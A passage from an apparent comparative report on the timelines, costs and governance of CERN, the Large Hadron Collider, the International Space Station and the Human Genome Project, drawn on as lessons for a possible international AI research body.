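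The choice of machines also reduced the risk. The smaller accelerator, a synchro-cyclotron, followed a known design, and the consultants wanted it so that Europeans could start experiments early. It began operating in 1957. The larger one, a proton synchrotron, relied on a beam-focusing method that physicists at Brookhaven, in the United States, had invented only in 1952. The CERN group finished it in November 1959, before Brookhaven finished its own.

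Kowarski attributes the head start to an ambitious, sharply defined goal, scientists' involvement in the organisational planning from the beginning, and the decision to fund the early work modestly while the lawyers finished their work. He directed one of the planning groups, so he was not a neutral judge. The dates support his point about early funding well. His other two explanations are plausible, but ITER also had a clear goal and plenty of scientists.

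### What the official history leaves out

In an essay about what a "CERN for AI" could learn from the original, Konrad Seifert argues that the official story is itself a piece of diplomacy. He thinks de Broglie did little beyond lending his name, and that the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who had wanted a shared accelerator since the 1940s, did most of the work. In his account, Rabi took up the plan because a joint laboratory without reactors would suit the United States by tying West Germany to its neighbours and drawing European effort away from nuclear weapons.

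The short history on CERN's website fits this complaint, since it goes straight from de Broglie's message to Rabi's resolution. But Kowarski's account, which CERN published in 1961, describes private talks among scientists and diplomats at the United Nations, Amaldi's contacts with Italian physicists in America, and a conversation between Amaldi and Rabi just before the Florence conference. It also shows that there was American support before anyone expressed it in public. CERN's popular histories leave out most of this diplomacy, but CERN did not hide it.

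Seifert's claims about American motives are harder to assess. He calls the essay a patchwork of inferences from 20 hours of research, and doesn't explain how he arrived at his estimate that CERN may have delayed French nuclear weapons by two to ten years. Strategic interests may well have helped, but he doesn't show how much.

His argument mainly affects which starting date to use. If Amaldi's discussions in 1946 count as the first serious proposal, the agreement took between five and six years instead of two. The later date is better for comparison with other projects, which also had private conversations before anyone made a public proposal. Still, a new programme would reach agreement as quickly as CERN did only if somebody had already done several years of persuading.

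### The Large Hadron Collider and its promised dates

The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets that steers two beams of protons into each other. Its main purpose was to find the Higgs boson, the particle that physicists needed to confirm their theory of how other particles get mass. CERN saved a great deal of money by building the LHC in a tunnel it had dug for an earlier machine, the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP).

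Physicists held a workshop on the Large Hadron Collider in 1984, and Giorgio Brianti presented a design the next year. The CERN Council, the governing body of member states, called it the right machine in December 1991 but did not yet agree to build it. In 1993, the US Congress cancelled a larger American rival, the Superconducting Super Collider. Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general from 1999 to 2003, recalls that some European governments asked why they should pay if the Americans had given up. *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), his interview with the historian Luisa Bonolis, is the fullest insider account of what followed.

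CERN's managers got approval for the Large Hadron Collider by proposing to install only two-thirds of the magnets at first and to look for outside money for the rest. The Council accepted in December 1994. In a press release, CERN (1994) promised experiments at 10 TeV (tera-electronvolts, a unit of particle energy) in 2004 and at the full 14 TeV by 2008. Many people, including Maiani, doubted that the reduced machine could work, so the plan was partly a way to get governments to commit.

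Japan, India, Russia, Canada and the United States offered contributions, and in December 1996 the CERN Council agreed to build the whole collider at once. CERN (1996) announced 2005 as the completion date. At the same meeting, the Council cut the members' annual payments by 7.5 per cent at first and 9.3 per cent from 2001, after one member state had asked to pay less. According to Maiani, that was Germany, which was struggling with the cost of reunification. He puts the total cut at 600 to 700 million francs over the construction period, and says that everyone then forgot about the cut.

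| Date of decision or event | Start of operation |
|---|---|
| December 1994 | 2004 at 10 TeV, with 14 TeV by 2008 |
| December 1996 | 2005 at 14 TeV |
| Position in autumn 2001 | 2006 |
| Plan of 2002 | 2007 |
| What happened | first beam in September 2008, first collisions in 2009 |

### The cost review of 2001

Firms had asked for about 30 per cent more than expected to assemble the main magnets, and Maiani ordered an estimate of everything CERN still had to pay for. The estimate, which arrived in September 2001, was 850 million francs over the budget of 2.6 billion. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) reports that only 480 million of this was for items in the original budget, an overrun of about 18 per cent. Most of the rest was for expenses such as computing and outside contractors, which managers had expected to cover from the laboratory's general spending.

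The original budget had no reserve for unexpected costs. Maiani describes the earlier practice as "planning for success". If a group said it needed 100, managers wrote down 80 and left the group to find the difference. This worked while the general budget had some slack, but the 1996 cut had removed that slack.

One delegate demanded Maiani's resignation. The Council set up an external review under Robert Aymar, who was then leading the ITER design work, while five internal teams looked for savings. The resulting plan closed the gap without raising the members' annual contributions:

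- CERN cut other science. It reduced the running time of its older accelerators by 30 per cent, planned to shut them down for all of 2005, and moved some of their engineers to the LHC.
- It postponed the start by two years, to 2007, and members agreed to keep their contributions constant for two years longer, until 2011.
- It borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank at 4 per cent interest. The loan did not pay for the overrun itself. It covered a few years in which suppliers' bills would exceed the members' steady payments.

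A longer schedule closes a funding gap because the members pay by the year. If a laboratory can spare 200 million francs a year for a new machine, two more years provide another 400 million without raising any government's annual payment. In December 2001 Maiani told Physics Today that a delay to ease the finances would be unacceptable. Within months he proposed a delay, saying that factories could not finish the superconducting cable before the end of 2005. In the interview he says that the factories did need the time, and that he had also been considering the financial advantage since the autumn. Nobody can therefore say how much of the delay was due to each reason.

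The new budget was much more reliable than the old one. In December 2002 managers estimated that the machine, its caverns and its supporting accelerators would cost 4.80 billion francs, including staff. CERN's table of construction costs gives 4.98 billion, less than 4 per cent more. Adding CERN's share of the detectors and computing brings the total to 6.51 billion.

The 2.6 billion budget excluded salaries, detectors and computing, so comparing that total with it gives a badly misleading overrun of 150 per cent. Materials for the machine ultimately cost 3.76 billion. Without the roughly 0.34 billion that the 2002 plan allowed for tests and supporting accelerators, the figure is about 3.42 billion, some 30 per cent above the first budget before adjusting for inflation. The corresponding overrun for the American share of ITER was about 250 per cent.

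### The magnet failure and the Higgs boson

Industry delivered the last of the main magnets in November 2006, only five months behind the 2002 schedule. A longer delay, of about a year, came from the line that carries liquid helium to cool the magnets. Its parts failed inspection when they arrived, and CERN took over the job.

Protons first circulated in the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, technicians were raising the current in the last section of magnets towards 9,300 amperes. *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) reports that electrical resistance appeared in a connection between two magnets at 8,700 amperes. A superconductor carries current without resistance, so the design allows for almost no heat in these joints, and even a small fault produces some. An explosion followed and destroyed about fifty magnets. Nobody was hurt, but engineers found poor connections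 all around the ring.

Replacing every joint right away would have taken much longer, so CERN installed sensitive monitors and ran the machine at reduced energy. Collisions began in 2009, and two detector teams announced the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012. Crews redid the joints from 2013, and in 2015 the collider reached 13 TeV, close to its design energy, ten years after the date promised in 1996. If CERN had waited for full energy before starting research, its main discovery would have come several years later.

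The LHC's first collisions came about four years late. Problems with the cable and funding account for roughly two of those years, the helium line for one and the accident for another. A national laboratory could have suffered any of the technical failures. The delay from the 1996 budget cut is the one most clearly due to CERN having many members, although a single government can also cut a budget or cancel a collider, as the United States had just done.

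### How CERN's members fund and govern it

Advocates of a similar body for AI usually attribute CERN's success to how it was set up. In Science|Business, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who campaign for such a body, list a treaty, independence from industry, stable public funding and a single site among the reasons. They don't compare CERN with laboratories that lacked these features, but the history of the LHC shows how several of them work.

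Each member state pays mostly in cash, and its share depends mainly on its national income, so governments do not have to renegotiate the split for every machine. CERN Council's *Draft Resolution Concerning the Bannier Procedure and the LHC Project* describes a procedure in which managers each year draw up estimates for the next five years, which gives both them and the governments warning of changes. Every state has one vote on the Council but two seats, usually filled by a scientist, who can judge whether a technical excuse is credible, and a government official, who knows what the finance ministry will accept. In 1994 the Council also began to require that the main budget decisions have the support of a majority of states that together pay at least 70 per cent of the budget. This prevents small contributors from outvoting the large ones.

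Since LEP was approved in 1981, CERN has built its large machines within a constant total budget, even when problems arise. In return, according to *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), the Council gives managers great freedom in how they spend the money. Maiani could therefore move engineers and funds between programmes, which ITER's director-general cannot do with components that members supply in kind.

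A single management could also settle conflicts quickly. In autumn 2000 physicists working on LEP saw hints of the Higgs boson and asked to run it for another year. An extension would have stopped the LHC excavation and cost about 120 million francs, and the scientific committees could not agree. Maiani and his directors decided to close LEP, and the Council backed them within weeks. The hints had pointed to a mass of about 115 GeV (a GeV is a thousandth of a TeV), but the LHC later found the particle at 125 GeV.

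These arrangements made CERN stable, but not necessarily fast. The constant budget carried the LHC through a crisis that might have ended a project with annual appropriations, but it also meant that CERN had to absorb the overrun partly by delaying the LHC and partly by cutting other research. The treaty did not stop members from cutting the budget in 1996, but it ensured that they stayed in CERN and made the cut together, by an agreed percentage.

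The LHC, too, was paid for partly in kind. Canada contributed equipment, and the United States built some of the focusing magnets. Japan gave money but suggested that CERN spend it in Japan, and Japanese firms then received orders for cable, which was a mild form of fair return. These contributions added to a machine whose design and core budget CERN controlled.

### The detectors

CERN built the collider, but separate collaborations of universities and institutes built most of the equipment that records the collisions. The largest are ATLAS and CMS. Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost* explains that each is an independent entity with its own funding, and that CERN is just one of its members. CERN paid 14 per cent of the cost of materials for ATLAS and 20 per cent for CMS.

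Members of a collaboration sign a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what each will contribute but lacks the force of a treaty. The CMS memorandum put the detector's cost at 465.7 million francs in 1995 prices. By October 2001 the CMS Collaboration (2001) was reporting "assured" income separately from the sums in the memorandum, which was sensible because nobody could compel a partner to pay.

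Dozens of institutes were making parts that had to fit together, which could have caused difficulties like ITER's, yet both detectors were ready to record collisions when the collider could supply them. The detector projects had some advantages over ITER. The partners were mostly physicists who wanted the data and would share in the discoveries, so a late institute was holding up its own research. CERN provided the site, the caverns and much of the engineering support. The collider was also late, which gave the detector builders several extra years. In 2000, when the official start was still 2005, their preparations were behind schedule too. The loose arrangement worked, but this case doesn't show whether it would have met the original date.

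### The high-luminosity upgrade

The detectors have since become the main cause of delay in CERN's next project, the high-luminosity upgrade of the LHC. The upgrade will use stronger magnets near ATLAS and CMS to raise the collision rate to as much as ten times the original design. Both detectors need extensive rebuilding to handle the higher rate.

Lamont reports in *Updated schedule for CERN's accelerators* that in September 2024 CERN delayed the shutdown for installation by seven and a half months and lengthened it by about four, which pushed the restart back by roughly a year, to June 2030. He mainly blames the detector upgrades, which the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had disrupted. The new inner tracker for ATLAS was on the critical path. A smaller problem was the drilling of 28 shafts into the tunnel. Planners had cut the time for this from six months to two in 2021, but had to restore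 the six months after talking to contractors.

The one-year figure covers only the latest revision to the schedule. When construction began in 2018, CERN expected to finish the upgrade by 2026, so it is now about four years behind that schedule. A shortage of money does not obviously explain the delay. Zerlauth (2025), the project's leader, put the budget at about $1.5 billion and said the project had already committed more than 80 per cent of it.

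The work has kept to the revised plan so far. Operators switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026, and crews began dismantling the sections beside ATLAS and CMS on 7 September. CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun* says that the first of the new focusing magnets should reach the tunnel at the start of 2029. This leaves less than a year and a half for installation and testing before the beams return.

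### CERN's four intervals

The main work of CERN's founding was the construction of the laboratory and its two accelerators, and that of the LHC was the construction that began, according to Maiani, in 1997.

| Interval | Founding of CERN | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | December 1949 to February 1952: 2 years 2 months | March 1984 to December 1994: 10 years 9 months |
| Set-up time | February 1952 to May 1954: 2 years 3 months | December 1994 to 1997: 2 to 3 years |
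| Time to first result | May 1954 to the first accelerator, 1957: about 3 years | 1997 to first collisions, 2009: about 12 years |
| Time to goal | May 1954 to the proton synchrotron, November 1959: 5 years 6 months | 1997 to the Higgs boson, July 2012: about 15 years |

Agreeing to found CERN took 4 years 9 months if we count until the convention entered into force, but joint work had begun long before then. The LHC's 1996 schedule implied about eight years from the start of construction to the first result. It actually took twelve years, about 50 per cent longer.

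Agreement on the LHC took five times as long as agreement on CERN, even though the treaty, the site and the staff already existed. This was partly because the LHC needed billions of francs from the beginning, whereas CERN's founders had asked for $250,000. The LHC was also less urgent. LEP did not start until 1989 and occupied the tunnel until the end of 2000, so agreeing on the LHC sooner would have brought the first collisions forward by much less than the time saved in reaching agreement.

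## The International Space Station, a project shared by rivals

The International Space Station depends on the United States and Russia, which were Cold War enemies before they built it and have since been at odds over Ukraine, whereas CERN's founders were mostly friendly neighbours. The two countries run the station with Europe, Japan and Canada, and neither can operate it alone. Because of this dependence, NASA, the US space agency, waited about two years for one Russian module. Later, Russian spacecraft kept the station occupied when NASA's own could not fly.

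### From Reagan's proposal to a finished station

In January 1984 Ronald Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied station within a decade and to invite other countries to take part. NASA first estimated that the station would cost $8 billion in 1984 prices and have a crew aboard by 1994, but it based these figures only on a concept. The United States reached understandings with Europe, Japan and Canada in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station*, it signed detailed agreements with them in September 1988, after the shuttle returned to flight.

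By then NASA had enlarged the design, found that it could not afford the larger version, and split it into two phases. The completion date moved from 1994 to early 1997 and then to mid-1999 (GAO, 1991), so the station was about five years late before Russia had any part in it. Meanwhile, the direct cost rose to $12.3 billion in 1984 prices, for a somewhat less capable station. Congress cut NASA's request for fiscal year 1988 almost in half, and some members wanted to end the project. The Congressional Research Service (2003) counts 22 failed attempts to do so through NASA's funding bills between 1991 and 2000.

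Bill Clinton ordered another redesign in March 1993 and asked NASA to consider bringing in Russia, which already operated the Mir station. By 1 November the two space agencies had agreed on a three-phase plan. American shuttles would first visit Mir, then the partners would assemble a basic station from American and Russian parts, and finally everyone would add the rest. Fifteen governments signed a new agreement in January 1998. The first module, Zarya, which Russia built and NASA paid for, reached orbit that November. A crew moved in two years later, and shuttle astronauts completed the assembly in July 2011.

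### What the cost totals include

Published figures for the American cost range from $17.4 billion to $118 billion, mostly because they cover different things.

| US total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $17.4 billion, NASA's 1993 forecast | Development from fiscal year 1994 to the end of assembly, without shuttle launches |
| $96 billion, GAO's 1998 forecast | Everything from 1985 through ten years of operation after assembly, including about $43 billion for shuttle launches |
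| $74.4 billion, spent by the end of fiscal year 2013 | $43.7 billion for development, operations and research, plus $30.7 billion for 37 shuttle flights |
| $118 billion, spent by 2022 | The $74 billion above, $11 billion for the earlier design and $33 billion for 2014–2022, including work on commercial crew vehicles |

The 2013 total comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Extending the Operational Life of the International Space Station Until 2024* (2014), which compares it with the $17.4 billion forecast. The total is more than four times the forecast, but the two are not directly comparable. The forecast left out shuttle flights, and the remaining $43.7 billion of the total includes more than a decade of running the station. GAO's *Space Station* (2003) reports that the original estimate had grown to $26.4 billion by 1998, an increase of 52 per cent. The overrun on NASA's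 original forecast was therefore probably between 50 and 150 per cent, before adjusting for inflation.

These totals exclude the other partners' spending. Europe, Canada and Japan expected to spend about $11 billion between them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), which had no reliable figure for Russia. Apart from American payments to Russia, the partners exchanged no money. They contributed hardware and services, much as ITER's members do. But NASA paid for most of the station and managed the whole programme, so it could pay for a substitute when a partner's part was late. ITER's central office has no comparable budget.

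### The forecast that Russia would save time and money

Under "Alpha", its station design from the summer of 1993, NASA would only have bought some Russian equipment. It expected that making Russia a full partner would save $2 billion and 15 months compared with that design.

| Milestone | Alpha plan | Plan with Russia as a partner | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shuttle assembly flight | September 1998 | December 1997 | December 1998 |
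| Crew stays aboard between shuttle visits | 2003 | 1998 | November 2000 |
| Assembly complete | September 2003 | June 2002 | July 2011 |

The two savings depended on each other. Of the $2 billion, $1.6 billion would come from finishing earlier, because NASA would count 15 fewer months of operating costs. Finishing earlier meant spending faster, but the administration had capped the budget at $2.1 billion a year. Russian hardware was supposed to free up the money. If it didn't, NASA could not pay for the faster schedule, and most of the expected saving would disappear.

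GAO's *Space Station* (July 1994) concluded that Russian participation would produce no net saving. It would cut about $0.5 billion from the station's budget but add $0.9 billion. Russia was also offering less than NASA had assumed, for example by providing Soyuz capsules as lifeboats only until assembly was complete. GAO found at least $1.4 billion in additional costs elsewhere in NASA's budget, including a $400 million contract with the Russian Space Agency and $746 million for two more shuttle flights. NASA objected that an additional flight cost only about $40 million in fuel and other expendables. Using NASA's figure, the additional costs would still be roughly $0.7 billion.

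Much of the expense came from moving the station to an orbit that suited Russian rockets. In an interim report that June, GAO said that raising the orbit's angle to the equator from 28.8 to 51.6 degrees would reduce the shuttle's payload by about a third and shorten the daily launch window from 50 minutes to 5.

GAO did not consider foreign policy, which was a major reason for inviting Russia. It agreed that the station would become more useful, with a crew of six instead of four and more electrical power. Astronauts could also start long experiments on Mir four years earlier than under the Alpha plan.

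The case for Russia's participation is stronger on schedule than on cost. A permanent crew arrived two years later than scheduled in the joint plan, but about three years earlier than Alpha would have allowed even if it had run on time. The station was completed, however, nine years behind the joint plan. The inspector general attributes the station's delays and cost growth mainly to underestimated technical complexity, changing US funding priorities and two shuttle accidents. Russian delays are not among these main causes, although they mattered a great deal in the early years.

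### How Zvezda held up the rest

Zvezda, also called the Service Module, was the first major component that Russia itself was to fund. It provided the crew's living quarters, life support and the engines to keep the station at the right altitude. Nobody could live aboard without it, so it was on the critical path.

In late 1995, NASA began to worry that the Russian government was underfunding the builders of the Zvezda module. The delivery date slipped by eight months, then again. By 1999 the module was nearly ready, but two of three Proton rockets, the type chosen to carry it, failed that year. Spaceflight Now's *Space Station* reports that investigators blamed poor workmanship in the engines. Zvezda launched on 12 July 2000, more than two years late.

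Meanwhile Zarya and the first American module, Unity, orbited without a resident crew for 19 months. *Zvezda module finally launched to space station* (Harwood, 2000) reports that about half a dozen major components were waiting for Zvezda to launch. Launches became more frequent as soon as it arrived. NASA's *Space Station 20th* records one launch to the station in the first half of 2000 and seven in the second, including the one that carried the first crew.

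Waiting was expensive because salaries and contractors' overheads continued. GAO's *International Space Station* (1998) estimated that each month of delay would cost more than $100 million. NASA also paid to protect itself against further Russian problems. The plan described in GAO's *Space Station* (1999) had three main parts:

- $261 million for a temporary American control module and changes to Zarya, in case Zvezda was later still.
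- About $730 million for a permanent American ability to raise the station's orbit and carry supplies, in case Russia could not provide enough cargo ships.
- Payments to the Russian Space Agency to keep its work going, with $60 million in 1998 and another $100 million planned for 1999. NASA received research time and other goods and services in return.

Together these cost about $1.2 billion, including $110 million that NASA took from the station's research budget. The money was meant to help NASA's partner finish its work and to let NASA continue without that partner if necessary.

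It would be unfair to blame Russia for the whole two-year delay. The American prime contractor, Boeing, was heading for an overrun of $986 million. In their report for 1997, NASA's safety advisers described the software schedule as "almost impossibly tight". If Zvezda had been on time, some other part might well have delayed the station.

### When the shuttle could not fly

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. It had not been to the station, but NASA grounded the remaining shuttles for more than two years. During that time the station relied entirely on two Russian vehicles, the three-seat Soyuz and the uncrewed Progress cargo ship.

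While the shuttles were grounded, Soyuz and Progress spacecraft could keep people aboard the station but could not continue its construction. A shuttle could carry about 36,000 pounds, seven times as much as a Progress and almost 35 times as much as a Soyuz. The partners therefore reduced the crew from three to two, stopped assembly and cut back research. NASA expected to lose at least a month for every month the shuttles were grounded. One section of the station's frame had reached Florida in July 2000 and, according to NASA's history of the period, did not fly until September 2006.

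It is impossible to measure how much time the Russian flights saved. Without them the crew would have had to leave, with nobody left to repair breakdowns, and the partners might have returned to a damaged station or lost it. The flights were possible because of the orbit that had reduced the shuttle's payload by a third. An advisory committee had recommended in 1993 that NASA choose an orbit Russian rockets could reach, and had listed a second way of getting to the station among the benefits of cooperation. The 1994 budget analysis listed the same orbit only as a cost.

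Politics limited this backup too. A US law of 2000, meant to discourage Russia from helping Iran's weapons programmes, restricted what NASA could pay for. Until Congress relaxed the restriction in 2005, Russia had to find the money for additional flights itself or ask the other partners for it. After the shuttles retired in 2011, Soyuz was the only way for people to reach the station until SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020. NASA expected to pay $70.7 million for a seat in fiscal year 2016.

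### Russia since 2022, and the exclusion of China

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended many scientific partnerships. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. The station partnership survived, though the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, said in July 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024. Russia later committed to staying until 2028, two years less than the other partners.

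Leaving would have been difficult for both sides. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) explains that the station needs Russian propulsion to maintain its altitude and orientation. NASA's plan to bring it down safely in 2031 relies on both Russian engines and a new American vehicle. In July 2026 Roscosmos announced an agreement to continue through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). That October, Москва 24's *Россия обсуждает с партнерами продление работы МКС до 2032 года* (2026) reported that Russia was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners.

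The two agencies also fly some of each other's crew, so that if one country's vehicle cannot fly, the station still has specialists who can maintain both halves. NASA confirmed in November 2026 that this arrangement would continue to 2030, according to Галкин in *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года*.

China has never been a partner in the station. Since 2011 a provision in US spending laws, known as the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese companies without specific permission. For an exception, NASA must certify that the contact poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. The law allows some multilateral contact, but it makes Chinese membership practically impossible. US limits on sharing AI research with China could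 obstruct a joint alignment programme in a similar way.

China built its own station, Tiangong, instead, launching its three modules within 18 months in 2021 and 2022. Tiangong is far smaller than the international station and followed almost thirty years of preparation, so comparing their construction times would be unfair. But exclusion from the international project did not stop China from acquiring the ability to build a station.

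Russia and China were in different positions. Russia joined during a friendly period, when it had years of experience with long stays in orbit and badly needed money. By the time relations worsened, each side depended on the other's equipment and could not quickly replace it. The station is therefore good evidence that rivals can keep a joint project going, but much weaker evidence that they can start one.

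### What the partners had to reveal

Each agency certifies its own part of the station, so the partners have not had to share everything. But NASA insisted on checking how Russia made its modules before attaching them. Over two years, it reviewed more than 265 Russian standards and other documents and judged the key standards acceptable. Boeing could watch tests of the Zarya module because NASA was paying for it. When NASA began sending money for the Zvezda module, NASA officials also examined Russian purchase orders and payment records.

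Access exposed faults but did not guarantee that anyone would fix them. NASA knew that Zvezda had too little protection from orbital debris and was noisy enough to harm the crew's hearing. It planned to waive the debris requirement and improve the module in orbit, because rejecting Zvezda would have delayed the station further.

Failures required more openness than normal operation did. When air began leaking through cracks in a tunnel attached to Zvezda, the agencies exchanged metal samples, welds and Russian investigation reports. By September 2024 they still had not found the root cause or agreed on how bad a leak they could tolerate.

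### The station's four intervals

The main work on the International Space Station is its assembly in orbit, which began with the Zarya module. Russia's entry changed the partnership so much that it needs its own column.

| Interval | Original partnership | From the invitation to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | January 1984 to September 1988: 4 years 8 months | March to November 1993: about 8 months |
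| Set-up time | September 1988 to November 1998: 10 years 2 months | November 1993 to November 1998: 5 years |
| Time to first result | November 1998 to the first crew, November 2000: 2 years | the same |
| Time to goal | November 1998 to completed assembly, July 2011: 12 years 8 months | the same |

The eight months ended with a plan agreed between two agencies. Governments did not sign the full agreement until January 1998, but joint research had already begun with the shuttle visits to Mir, which started in 1995.

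The partners had been making parts for years before Zarya flew, and had produced more than 358,000 pounds of flight hardware by the end of 1997. Counting from the start of manufacturing, roughly as for ITER and the Large Hadron Collider, would shorten the set-up interval and lengthen the last two. The joint plan allowed four and a half years from the first shuttle assembly flight to completion, but the partners took a little over twelve and a half, nearly three times as long.

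## The Human Genome Project, which finished early

Unlike the space station, the Human Genome Project finished more than two years ahead of schedule. It aimed to read the human genome, the complete set of genetic instructions in human DNA. DNA carries these instructions in the order of its bases, which are chemical units of four kinds, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them. Finding their order is called sequencing. Twenty centres in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States eventually shared the work, without a treaty or a common budget.

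### The plan of 1990 and the result

Robert Sinsheimer, the chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, called the first serious meeting about sequencing the human genome in 1985. The US Department of Energy, which studied the genetic effects of radiation, decided to fund research the next year. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project at about $200 million a year, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, joined in. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, later became the third large funder. *The Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, covers much of this history. The three led the project at its three funders, so they had good reason to present it well.

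The joint plan of NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), kept the proposed budget and took effect on 1 October 1990. It called for laboratories to read only 10 million bases of human DNA in the first five years, about a third of 1 per cent of the genome. Meanwhile they would improve their methods and map recognisable markers on each chromosome. They also hoped to cut the cost of sequencing to 50 cents a base. Even at that price, sequencing the whole genome would have cost $1.5 billion, half the total budget.

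The centres announced a draft on 26 June 2000 and a finished version on 14 April 2003. Officials had told Congress that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end in 2005. The final cost was $2.7 billion, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project.

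Francis Collins, NHGRI's director, claimed this 10 per cent saving only for the American share, according to CBS News' *Genome Map Completed*. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002) also treats the $3 billion as American money, with spending by Wellcome and other governments on top. Wellcome spent £150 million on its centre near Cambridge, according to the Sanger Institute's *The Finished Human Genome*. That was about $240 million at the 1999 exchange rate, nearly as much as the Americans saved. The total for all six countries may therefore have been close to $3 billion.

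The project finished early without generous funding at the start. *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins and Galas, 1993) reported that the two agencies received $170.6 million in 1993, against a projected need of $218.9 million.

### How the centres divided the genome

Sequencing machines of the period could read only a few hundred bases at a time. The project's scientists therefore cut the genome into larger pieces and mapped their order. A centre could then break up one piece, read the fragments and reassemble them by matching their overlaps. In *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*, Travis quotes the geneticist Eric Lander, who compared this to dividing a book into chapters before shredding each one. Because scientists knew where each piece belonged, a centre could work on its own pieces without waiting for other centres. Birney (2021) notes in *The International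 Human Genome Project* that the map also let particular groups deliver whole chromosomes.

The centres still needed a way to avoid sequencing the same piece twice. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust sponsored a meeting in Bermuda, partly to agree on who would work on which regions, according to Wellcome Collection's *International Strategy Meetings*. Participants agreed to report their intentions to the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of scientists, which would publish them online. A second meeting, in 1997, limited what a centre could claim. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* gives these rules:

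- A claim lasted for at most one year.
- A region had to be at least 1 million bases long, and the centre had to sequence everything between its two end markers.
- A centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released in the previous year.
- Most of the sequence could contain at most one error in 10,000 bases, and the original centre was responsible for closing any gaps.

Suppose a centre that released 4 million bases last year reserves about 12 million for this year. If it finishes only 5 million this year, its claim to the other 7 million lapses and a faster centre can take them. The slow centre can then reserve about 15 million for the following year, while one that finished all 12 million can reserve 36 million. The rules moved work towards the centres that were completing it and stopped anyone from blocking a valuable region for long.

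The best-known Bermuda rules concern publication. American funders had previously given researchers six months to release their data. Under the Bermuda Principles, centres would put their sequence in public databases as soon as possible, and the project soon adopted a limit of 24 hours for assembled stretches of more than 1,000 or 2,000 bases. Participants wanted to keep the genome free for everyone to use, but they also had practical reasons. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace daily sharing to biologists studying the worm *C. elegans*, who used it to check quality and coordinate their laboratories.

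Daily release reduced duplication because each centre could see almost immediately what the others had done. It also made work easier to hand over. If a centre fell behind, its replacement could download everything sequenced so far and continue, knowing what standard the finished work had to meet. By contrast, a half-finished ITER magnet is far less useful to a factory in another country.

Each laboratory had randomly chosen files checked by two other centres. NHGRI staff followed every centre's output through weekly reports and could reassign the finishing of a region. According to Collins and colleagues they never had to, so the handover rule for finishing remained largely untested. But funders had moved work between centres at an earlier stage. NIH phased out centres that produced too little, and in 1998 Wellcome raised its centre's share from a sixth of the genome to a third.

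Agreement on the Bermuda Principles also came partly from the main funders' leverage. NIH and Wellcome paid for about 90 per cent of the human sequencing, so they could largely set the terms. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that Germany, Japan and France needed exceptions from their own existing or planned data rules to stay in the project.

### Which targets moved, and when

The project's leaders revised their targets every few years, and those for sequencing always became more ambitious.

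| Date of plan | Interim target for sequencing | Complete genome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 million bases of human DNA in the first five years | 2005 |
| October 1993 | 80 million bases, from all organisms, by September 1998 | 2005 |
| September 1998 | One-third of the human genome finished, and at least 90 per cent covered by draft or finished sequence, by the end of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | At least 90 per cent in draft by spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
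| What happened | Draft announced in June 2000 | April 2003 |

The project revised its first plan in 1993, two years before the plan was due to expire, because mapping was going well. But Collins and Galas warned that laboratories could not yet sequence DNA fast enough, and that finishing by 2005 would require investing $100 million a year in sequencing technology, starting immediately.

Five years later the laboratories had sequenced 291 million bases, more than three times the target. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) presented this as a reason for confidence in the new date. But only 180 million of those bases were human, about 6 per cent of the genome, and the project had already used eight of its 15 years. That share did not reflect the early work on maps and methods, so anyone who judged progress by it would have expected the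 project to finish decades late.

NHGRI also stated in 1998 that the project had met or exceeded all its proposed goals, but this was true only if one ignored a training goal that the leaders had dropped. The 1990 plan called for the agencies to support about 600 trainees a year by the fifth year. In 1993 Collins and Galas called this unattainable because universities lacked the capacity to train so many people in the required combination of subjects. The new plan gave no number.

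The project easily beat its interim target for 2001. The 1998 plan had called for a third of the genome to be in finished form by the end of 2001. Maher reports in *A Flood in Genomics* that 55 per cent was finished about nine months after the draft's publication in February of that year.

### Why it finished early

The most obvious reason the project finished early is that sequencing became cheaper. The technology of 1990 could have done the job, but it would have taken an unacceptable amount of time and money, according to *Human Genome Research*. The project therefore spent its early years trying to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient. In autumn 1998, finished sequence still cost about 50 cents a base at the large centres. By November 2002 it cost less than 9 cents, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*.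 For 3 billion bases, the cost fell from about $1.5 billion to less than $270 million.

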